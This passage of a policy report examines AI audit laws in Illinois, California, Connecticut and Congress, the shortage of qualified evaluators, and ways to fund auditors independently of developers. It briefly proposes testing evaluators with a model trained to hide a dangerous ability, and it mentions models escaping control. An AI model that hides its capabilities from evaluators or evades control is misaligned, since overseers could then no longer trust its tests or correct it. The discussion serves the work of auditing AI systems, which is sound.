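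None of the company programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed offers long-term access that renews automatically. A grant with three years of guaranteed funding would therefore give an evaluator more control than company credits would, even if the credits were worth more.

For closed models, Kenya would still need an agreement with each developer. The network could request access for all ten members, which a developer would probably find harder to refuse than a request from Kenya alone. But the United States would have to support that request, and in 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models even from British testers.

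## US audit laws and the supply of auditors

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first US state to do so, and nobody has settled who is qualified to do the audits. California and Connecticut have passed laws that provide for approving auditors but don't require any developer to use one. Two proposals in Congress would license auditors and require developers to hire them. Most of these measures call the auditors independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

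### Illinois requires audits but approves no auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already made large developers publish safety information and report incidents (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but neither required an annual independent audit.

The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of them to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to create a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these requirements but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that follows a weak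 framework could pass.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though the fee can't depend on the result and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must show competence, including experience "employing or contracting with" experts in frontier model safety. A large accountancy firm could probably meet that test by taking on a few specialists. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, but there are no settled equivalent standards for frontier AI.

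The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The law doesn't mention running the model. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor could still review a policy document under those rules, but would have serious difficulty tracing how hundreds of test results led to a release decision.

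The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must name the people who carried out the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. Readers should therefore be able to recognise a superficial audit, unless the redactions are extensive.

A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The Illinois law makes no exception for a developer that can't find an auditor, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lets a developer proceed after a failed search. In a shortage, an Illinois developer would have to risk the penalty or hire a less capable auditor. The attorney general, who alone can sue, might not pursue a company that had searched in good faith, but a cautious company would probably hire whoever was available.

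### California and Connecticut approve auditors but require no audits

California's governor signed two companion laws on 9 September 2026. The first gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for becoming an IVO. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, for example after a lapse in cybersecurity. An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses. The law gives IVOs no right of access and explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire one.

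The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody can sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a simple test of whether a model can write attack code probably wouldn't count.

Running the registry could be expensive. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $50,000 a year, which a consultancy could afford more easily than a small nonprofit.

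Illinois's first audits are due in the same month as California's deadline for IVO criteria, and a year before the registry has to open. Illinois developers therefore can't rely on a California designation when choosing their first auditor, although it could help later.

California's legislators had tried to require audits before. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, required an annual audit, but the final law did not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several other bills that lost their audit requirements or failed to pass. It quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct and resources. Their description was largely accurate, although they opposed the registry and had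 an interest in describing the field as unready.

Connecticut passed HB 5222 in May 2026. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, the law creates a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Participation is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm. Fear of being sued could therefore create some demand for auditors even without a mandate.

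### Two proposals in Congress

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed through the Commerce Department. CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, would also develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would also require audits twice a year, with CAISI licensing the auditors. Developers would have to give the auditors timely access to unredacted materials, personnel and records. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* considers the draft stronger than the Illinois law because auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate as well as whether the developer followed them.

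The June text didn't require a developer to act on an auditor's recommendations. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the introduced version would. That would give a hired auditor power close to a regulator's and make its competence far more important.

The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present allocation, and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection would help small organisations enter the market, since they might struggle to insure themselves against a claim from a huge developer, but it would also protect careless auditors.

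In return, the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years, which could suspend the Illinois audits before a federal system was ready. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. The proposal was still a discussion draft in October. If the FRONTIER AI Act hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

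### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

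The accord could bring in auditors sooner than the Illinois law, because the companies don't have to wait until 2028. OpenAI has already presented its agreements with embedded assessors as support for its commitments. But a company that later found an audit inconvenient could narrow or drop it without breaking any law.

Signing the accord won't excuse a company from the Illinois audit. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules, but only if that document requires equivalent independent audits.

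| Measure | Who must have an audit | Who qualifies auditors | Who pays | Guaranteed access | If no qualified auditor exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No licensing body; the developer chooses | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No exception; penalties possible |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | The audited company may pay | None under SB 813 | No audit takes place |
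| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Companies go without verification |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Commerce Department | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large frontier developers, twice a year | CAISI | Presumably the developer, which hires the auditor | Unredacted materials, personnel and records | Unconfirmed |
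| White House accord | Six signatories, by promise only | No licensing body known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No legal consequence |

### How many auditors the laws would need

Suppose six developers each have two assessments a year, and each assessment takes six people three months. Each assessment would then take 18 person-months, and all twelve would take 18 person-years. If each developer had only the annual Illinois audit, the total would be nine person-years a year. A permanent team of six at each developer would take 36 people.

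These numbers are large relative to the organisations that could supply the people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, including managers and engineers who don't assess developers. Eighteen people would be more than a third of its staff, and 36 would be more than 70 per cent. METR already has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has committed six to OpenAI for four months. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, but it works for the British government and doesn't sell audits.

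Timing could make the shortage worse. If the six developers spread their assessments evenly through the year, three would be under way at any time and 18 people could do them all. They would need 36 people if they all wanted their audits in the same three months. Illinois's audit duty begins on the same date for every developer that already qualifies, so its first audits could bunch together.

Money is a smaller obstacle. At METR's highest 2024 salary of $243,560, 18 people would cost about $4.4 million a year before benefits and overheads. That is roughly $730,000 per developer, or about 0.15 per cent of the revenue at which the Illinois duty starts to apply.

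The estimate depends most on what the auditor has to do. Checking that a developer followed its own procedures might take a few people several weeks, and many of them could be ordinary auditors. Judging whether those procedures would stop a model from escaping control could take much longer than three months. It would also require people who can test models, who are in short supply.

### Where auditors come from

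*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with frontier developers' staff and the evaluators they already hire. Uma Kalkar and her co-authors cite work by the Center for Democracy & Technology that describes evaluators and developers as having close social ties and similar beliefs about which AI risks matter. An auditor who owns no shares in a developer could still overlook a problem because they think about it the same way the developer does.

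Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would reduce the number of available auditors. Kalkar and her co-authors endorse a proposal that evaluators should recuse themselves if they or close relatives hold shares in the company. Illinois bars financial interests between the developer and the audit firm, but it only requires the report to disclose individual auditors' conflicts. A former OpenAI engineer who still holds OpenAI shares might therefore be able to help audit OpenAI if the report discloses the conflict.

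According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, early amendments to the California bill tightened the limits on moving between auditors and the companies they audit. One draft would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Under that ban alone, the hope of a job soon after the audit could still influence an auditor. A longer ban would reduce this influence, but it might also deter good engineers from becoming auditors.

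The Illinois law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's business selling services based on Claude gives it one in Anthropic. California's registry law is broader and covers any business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, so Accenture might find it harder to audit Anthropic there.

Pay affects the agencies that approve auditors as well as the auditors. Someone in California's government will have to judge whether an applicant's method for testing biological risk is sound. That person could probably earn more by working for the applicant or the developer. Kalkar and her co-authors suggest that placing this work outside government may be wise, to avoid salary caps and political interference. An outside body would still have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

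### Training and certification

Nobody can yet certify AI evaluators the way professional bodies certify accountants. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* says neither the criteria nor the institutions for doing so exist. It proposes a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, modelled on an existing qualification in AI governance. Holders might have to renew it periodically, as holders of one privacy qualification must every two years. Specialist versions could cover particular industries or regions.

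An exam alone would be a poor test of AI evaluators. Forensic laboratories also use proficiency tests, in which analysts examine samples whose correct answers the organisers know. Where possible, the organisers mix these samples into routine work so that analysts don't know which cases are tests. An examiner could test AI evaluators' skill in elicitation by training an open-weight model to hide a dangerous ability and seeing whether candidates find it.

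Even a skilled evaluator can use a method that doesn't support their conclusion. A team might run a cyber benchmark perfectly even though its score is weak evidence about real attacks. Kalkar and her co-authors therefore want separate research institutions to check the methods, and auditors to say when no reliable method exists for a question. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid audit result, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information.

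One relevant standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for bodies that certify a company's system for managing AI. It could help Illinois auditors check whether a developer assigns responsibilities clearly and keeps proper records, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. Auditors who rely on existing standards will tend to examine paperwork more closely than models.

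### Whether a mandate creates the market

Supporters of early mandates argue that few people will train as auditors, and few investors will fund audit firms, until developers have to buy audits. Legislators who wait for a mature profession could wait indefinitely, because opponents can cite the lack of auditors against every mandate. Illinois gives the market almost 18 months between the law's signature and the start of the audit requirement. The recent growth of commercial evaluators and Accenture's quick entry suggest that companies will supply evaluations when developers are willing to pay for them.

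A mandate could also improve an auditor's bargaining position. Today a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can usually release its model without that evaluator's approval. If the law requires an audit and only a few organisations are qualified, the developer has to agree on terms with one of them.

That advantage disappears if almost anyone can qualify as an auditor. A developer that finds METR too demanding could turn to a general audit firm that has hired two specialists, and the law would treat both audits alike. The firm would have little reason to spend money on difficult tests that might annoy its client. Kalkar and her co-authors warn that evaluation could shrink to "streamlined checklists". The Illinois law is vulnerable to this because it has no licensing body and the audits it requires mainly check compliance.

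Strict qualifications would protect quality but could leave developers unable to find an auditor on time. Anthropic's proposals contain the same tension. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic called in June 2026 for a law that would require independent evaluation within six months of enactment. It also asked governments to write standards for evaluators, explore licensing, and arrange funding for new organisations. Much of this work would probably take longer than six months.

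The evidence favours passing a mandate early but phasing in its demands. Illinois could begin with compliance audits in 2028 and add an assessment of adequacy once enough auditors had passed practical tests. It could also adopt the EU's exception for failed searches, as long as it required developers to publish whom they approached and why each one declined. Legislators could then see whether the problem was a shortage of auditors or the terms developers offered. The state agency that receives the audit reports must recommend any changes to the law every year from 2029, so it could propose these changes then.

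### Ordinary uses of AI

The Illinois law and both federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks from a few large developers. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 is narrower. It would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Kalkar and her co-authors object that this neglects smaller harms that are already common. A company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent check. An audit of the model's developer wouldn't show whether the screening treats disabled applicants fairly. Two of the paper's authors run a project that tests AI in everyday use, so they have a professional interest in a broader mandate, but the gap they describe is real. Connecticut's pilot is the clearest exception because it covers AI systems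 in use.

If two people needed a month to audit each ordinary deployment, auditing 1,000 deployments a year would take about 167 person-years, nine times the estimate for frontier developers. Most of these auditors would need different skills, such as knowledge of employment law, medicine or accessibility, so they wouldn't all come from METR's small pool. Lawmakers could also limit audits to uses where mistakes are severe or hard to reverse and no existing regulator can check them.

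These auditors would still depend on developers for information. An employer that buys a screening tool rarely knows how the underlying model was trained or tested. Kalkar and her co-authors describe a similar problem in Michigan, where the unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor general complete and timely data, which impeded the audits. California's SB 813 would let an IVO assess a hiring tool, but it wouldn't require the model's developer to answer the IVO's questions.

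## Ways to pay evaluators without letting developers choose them

Developers will choose and pay the auditors that Illinois requires from 2028, so auditors will have an incentive to be lenient in order to be rehired. Other industries have had the same problem, and some no longer let the company under review choose its reviewer.

### The credit-rating agencies before 2008

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* compares today's AI evaluations with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Banks pooled large numbers of home loans and sold investors securities that paid out as the homeowners repaid. The banks paid agencies to rate these securities and wanted the top grade, AAA, because many investors would buy nothing riskier.

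If one credit rating agency refused to give a security an AAA rating, the bank could go to another, so strict agencies lost fees to lenient ones. Many securities that depended on risky loans received AAA ratings, and investors relied on those ratings. When the housing market collapsed, the securities lost much of their value and the agencies sharply downgraded them.

The comparison with credit rating agencies holds for the basic incentive, since AI developers also choose among a few evaluators who want repeat business. But an American developer can usually release a model without outside evaluation, so it has less reason to shop around than a bank that needed a rating. Mandatory audits would give it more reason to shop around. AI evaluators also rarely reduce their findings to a single grade, and some, such as METR, charge developers nothing.

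Besides being lenient, the agencies underestimated how many borrowers could default at the same time. An AI evaluator with perfect incentives could make a similar mistake if its tests were poor.

Issuers still generally choose and pay the agencies that rate them, as they did before the crisis. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea.

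### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, there is little evidence on how well other payment models work. Some of the best comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013. They assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then repeated some of the measurements.

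These changes reduced false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, and the factories in the group also cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether separate payment would have worked without the repeat measurements. Measuring a factory's pollution again is also much easier than repeating a test of an unreleased AI model.

### Six existing schemes

| Scheme | Who pays | Who selects the reviewer | Who sets the amount | Main weakness |
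|---|---|---|---|---|
| US audit overseer (PCAOB) | Public companies and broker-dealers | Companies choose their auditors; the PCAOB inspects the auditors' work | The PCAOB, with government approval | Government can cut its budget |
| US drug review (FDA) | Drug companies, alongside taxpayers | Nobody, because the FDA does the review | The FDA, under a legal formula | Deadlines may encourage hasty approval |
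| UK skilled-person reviews | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | The reviewer's contract | The firm sometimes chooses |
| Health Effects Institute | US government and vehicle makers | Independent committees judge projects | The funders | Either side could reduce its support |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | The Board decides content appeals itself | Meta | Needs new money from Meta |
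| Germany's TÜV bodies | Usually the customer | Usually the customer | Mostly the inspection company | The customer can choose a lenient inspector |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit that Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million and needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator (PCAOB, 2025).

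Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory annual fee, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget board member salaries in historic move* reports that the 2026 fee is $306 million, with public companies paying $280.3 million and broker-dealers the rest.

That fee pays for the overseer, while companies still choose and pay their auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting money from an industry, but not for separating who pays the auditor from who selects it. An AI scheme that copied it exactly would keep the original incentive and add an inspector to catch the worst cases.

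Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s review of their clinical trials, but a company that dislikes the FDA's standards can't take its drug to another American regulator. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and industry fees of all kinds have supplied nearly half of the FDA's total budget in recent years.

Reviews became much faster after the drug fees began, partly because the money paid for more reviewers. But Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate targets that include review deadlines. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. The finding suggests that an AI fund should be careful about promising developers fast results,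 even if they have no say in choosing the evaluators.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order an outside expert, called a skilled person, to review a financial firm. The firm pays, but either the FCA or the firm can appoint the expert. Appointment by the FCA stops the firm from shopping around, whereas an expert chosen by the firm may still hope for more of its business. These reviews are useful for investigating a particular concern, but someone must first decide that one is necessary, so a similar power over AI developers wouldn't by itself provide regular tests of new models.

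The Health Effects Institute uses money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor industry to study the health effects of air pollution. One committee oversees research and another reviews the results, both independently of the funders. This arrangement is a closer model for research into evaluation methods than for the evaluation of a particular company's product.

Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep users' posts. The money was meant to last six years, at about $22 million a year. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must consent before one can end early. Meta can't take the money back, but the Board needs new funding periodically to keep operating, and Meta announced more in May 2026.

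Germany's TÜV bodies grew out of a boiler explosion that killed one person at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The link to insurance was valuable because an insurer that overlooks a fault has to pay if the boiler explodes.

Today's TÜV companies are large commercial inspectors with a long history, and the client often chooses and pays them. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of one such company, TÜV SÜD, certified for Vale that one of its mining dams was stable. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed about 270 people.

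### A compulsory pooled fund

Uma Kalkar and her co-authors propose a law that would make AI companies pay into a common fund for evaluations. A designation body would decide which evaluators are qualified and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator would collect the money, assign evaluators and pay them. It would operate under the designation body but have separate governors, with no role for AI companies or evaluators. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees.

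For each job, qualified evaluators would submit plans describing their proposed tests, staff and security. A committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, so the cheapest bidder couldn't win with a poor test. If several evaluators had adequate plans, the committee could rotate the work among them or choose competitively. The developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but couldn't pick a replacement.

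The administrator would pay the evaluator at agreed stages, such as when it finished collecting data or delivered the evidence. The evaluator would earn no bonus for a favourable finding or for finding more faults. The administrator wouldn't normally see the findings, which should make it harder to reward or punish the evaluator for them.

Kalkar and her co-authors divide the fund into five accounts but don't say how large each should be. The amounts below are a hypothetical division of $100 million.

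| Account | What it pays for | Hypothetical amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Regular evaluations | $50 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incidents and disputed findings | $20 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable tests and grants to new evaluators | $15 million |
| Public reporting | Combined findings from many evaluations | $5 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and financial audits | $10 million |

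The protected reserve may be the best part of the proposal. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use, so another team could check a suspiciously reassuring result. The repeat measurements in Gujarat served a similar purpose. The reserve could also have paid for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which METR's donors had to fund.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary version in July 2025. Companies would contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by a nonprofit. Applied to the companies' total capital spending at the time, that rate would have come to about $10 million to $50 million each. The fund would select and pay the assessors, who would move to a different developer after a set period.

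Koivula and Tlaie cited the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but it is now running down. Companies that can leave a fund or stop contributing to it have a good deal of influence over it, even if they never choose an assessor.

### What a 0.1 per cent levy would buy

If AI companies had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million a year. A developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the Illinois audits, would pay $500,000. By comparison, METR's recent commitments from donors come to about $71 million and may have to last several years.

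*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A more thorough one, in which auditors rely mainly on their own evidence, might cost $1 million or more. At that price, two thorough audits a year at each of six developers would cost at least $12 million, leaving up to $38 million in the hypothetical core account. Small developers would pay less than the price of a thorough audit and large ones would pay more, which seems fair if the largest developers create the largest risks.

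Tokens could quickly use up the remaining $38 million, which would pay for the hypothetical test with week-long tasks on only six models at $5.5 million each. Most of the money spent on closed models would also go back to their developers, who would profit from selling tokens to their own evaluators.

Deciding which revenue a levy should cover is also difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from AI, but Google and Microsoft also use AI to improve advertising, search and office software. A levy on all of Google's and Microsoft's revenue would charge them for businesses that have little to do with advanced models, while a levy on AI revenue alone would encourage them to label that revenue as something else. Basing the levy on capital spending raises a similar problem, because one data centre can serve many products.

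### Access has to come with the money

Even a fund with $100 million can't test a closed model before release unless its developer cooperates. The law that creates the levy would also have to make developers provide the model, the versions with fewer safeguards, enough time to test them, and the tokens needed for testing. The developer could provide the tokens free or at the cost of running the machines, with a minimum speed like the one the European Commission can set.

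Kalkar and her co-authors would let an arbitration authority settle disputes over access. A developer that objected to a request would have to suggest another way to provide the evidence, and the authority's decision would be binding. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can. This would give companies a strong incentive to grant access if customers, insurers or regulators relied on the audit.

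Even then, an evaluator that uses a developer's free tokens for its own research, as METR does, could lose them after a critical audit. The fund could reduce this risk by using its shared-methods account to buy tokens for general safety research, or by barring developers from withdrawing free tokens during an audit and for a year or two afterwards.

### Letting developers pay but not select

Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select". MINT Research reports that he raised it on X as one option alongside pooled funding. He was more confident that the field should choose an explicit policy than he was about which one. He feared that evaluators would otherwise drift into taking developers' money under weak standards, as financial auditors had.

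AVERI hasn't committed to this rule as the solution. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommends no particular payment model, though it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. For the two highest of its four audit levels, the paper would require payment from a source other than the audited company.

AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, and it did not charge for its trial evaluation of Google's Gemini. According to MINT Research, it does accept API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) makes the same distinction between cash and credits.

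A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each developer and send the developer the bill. This would be easier to introduce than a pooled fund, because each developer would pay for its own audit and the regulator wouldn't have to decide what counts as AI revenue. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already does something similar when it appoints a "skilled person" itself to review a firm.

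The regulator would need to approve the scope and budget, or an evaluator with a guaranteed payer could charge too much. It would also need to limit other business between the evaluator and the developer. Outside AI, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. An evaluator that worked equally for six developers and no one else would get nearly 17 per cent of its fees from each, which is above both limits. A limit for AI would therefore have to be higher or apply mainly to evaluators with other customers.

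Insurers could also pay evaluators. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want an accurate audit. Audits paid for by insurers worked for boilers partly because each explosion was local. An AI system could cause the same harm in thousands of places at once, and an insurer might refuse to cover that. Insurance therefore looks more promising for ordinary business losses than for catastrophes.

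### How each design could fail

| Design | Capture by industry | Political cuts | Refusal to pay | Fall in industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays, regulator selects | Evaluators may seek other work from developers | Regulator may lack staff to assign and supervise audits | Regulator must enforce each bill | Little effect unless a developer becomes insolvent |
| Compulsory pooled fund | Companies may influence the administrator informally | Government can lower the levy | Fund can collect it as a legal debt | A percentage levy falls too |
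| Fees to a public reviewer | Industry may negotiate faster or lighter reviews | Legislature can let the fees lapse | No fee, no review and no permission to sell | Fewer applications bring in less money |
| Voluntary trust or fund | Founders may withhold new money | Little direct effect | Nobody can force a contribution | Contributions are easy to cut |
| Public and industry money together | Independent committees help | Public share may fall | Industry share may stop | Public share can continue |

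The PCAOB's recent history shows that a body funded by companies is still exposed to political cuts. Reducing its budget saves taxpayers almost nothing, yet in January 2026 the SEC approved a budget 9.4 per cent smaller than the year before. The SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and other board members' pay by 42 per cent, according to CFO Dive. The PCAOB's total fee fell by nearly a fifth, from $375.9 million to $306 million, and it expected to lose 47 of its 864 staff during the year. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports a further reduction, to about 12 per cent below the 2025 level.

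SEC chairman Paul Atkins defended the agency's control of the PCAOB's budget. According to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), he called budget oversight a "crucial check" on the board's authority and described its fee as in effect a tax. He has a point, because companies can't refuse the fee and an unsupervised board could keep raising it. An AI fund could combine oversight with independence by fixing its fees for three to five years, with an independent review before any large change. A new legislature could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

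The PCAOB has also changed in ways that could weaken its scrutiny of auditors. The SEC replaced several board members and appointed a retired partner of the audit firm EY as chair, though new administrations often replace members (JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports a plan to close the office that represents investors. The board has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

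None of this proves that audit firms control the PCAOB. Former EY employees know how audits go wrong, and an AI overseer would likewise struggle to find experts who had never worked for a developer. Kalkar's proposal bars companies and evaluators from governing the fund, but former employees could still fill many of its posts. A ban on holding shares and a waiting period before returning to a developer would help. So would publishing the reasons for each assignment, because outsiders could then see whether strict evaluators stopped getting work.

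Evaluators can also come to depend on a pooled fund. An evaluator whose only income is the fund's contracts may avoid criticising the designation body, or may favour the kinds of risk that the body cares about. This is a milder problem than depending on the company under test, but it is a good reason to keep some donor-funded evaluators outside the scheme.

A voluntary fund can do very little if a developer refuses to pay. If a company that provides $40 million of a $100 million fund leaves, the fund must either cut its work by 40 per cent or ask the company's competitors to pay for auditing it. A compulsory fund can go to court, but the case may take longer than the model stays on the market. Kalkar and her co-authors would therefore require payment in advance. Making release conditional on payment, as the FDA's system effectively does, would be stronger still, but it would let the fund's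 administrator delay a product over an accounting dispute.

A fall in revenue is easier to plan for. If combined revenue dropped from $100 billion to $60 billion, a 0.1 per cent levy would raise $60 million instead of $100 million. The fund might still need the full $100 million, because companies might release just as many models and financial trouble could tempt them to spend less on safety. Covering the gap for two years would take $80 million, which is four years' contributions to the hypothetical protected reserve. A separate reserve for revenue shortfalls would be better, since the fund might also need to investigate an accident during a downturn.

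The fund could instead set a budget first and divide it among the companies according to their revenue. Raising $100 million from $60 billion in revenue would push the rate up to about 0.17 per cent. This would protect evaluators from an industry slump at a fairly small cost to developers, but companies would probably lobby hardest against the higher rate when their profits were falling.
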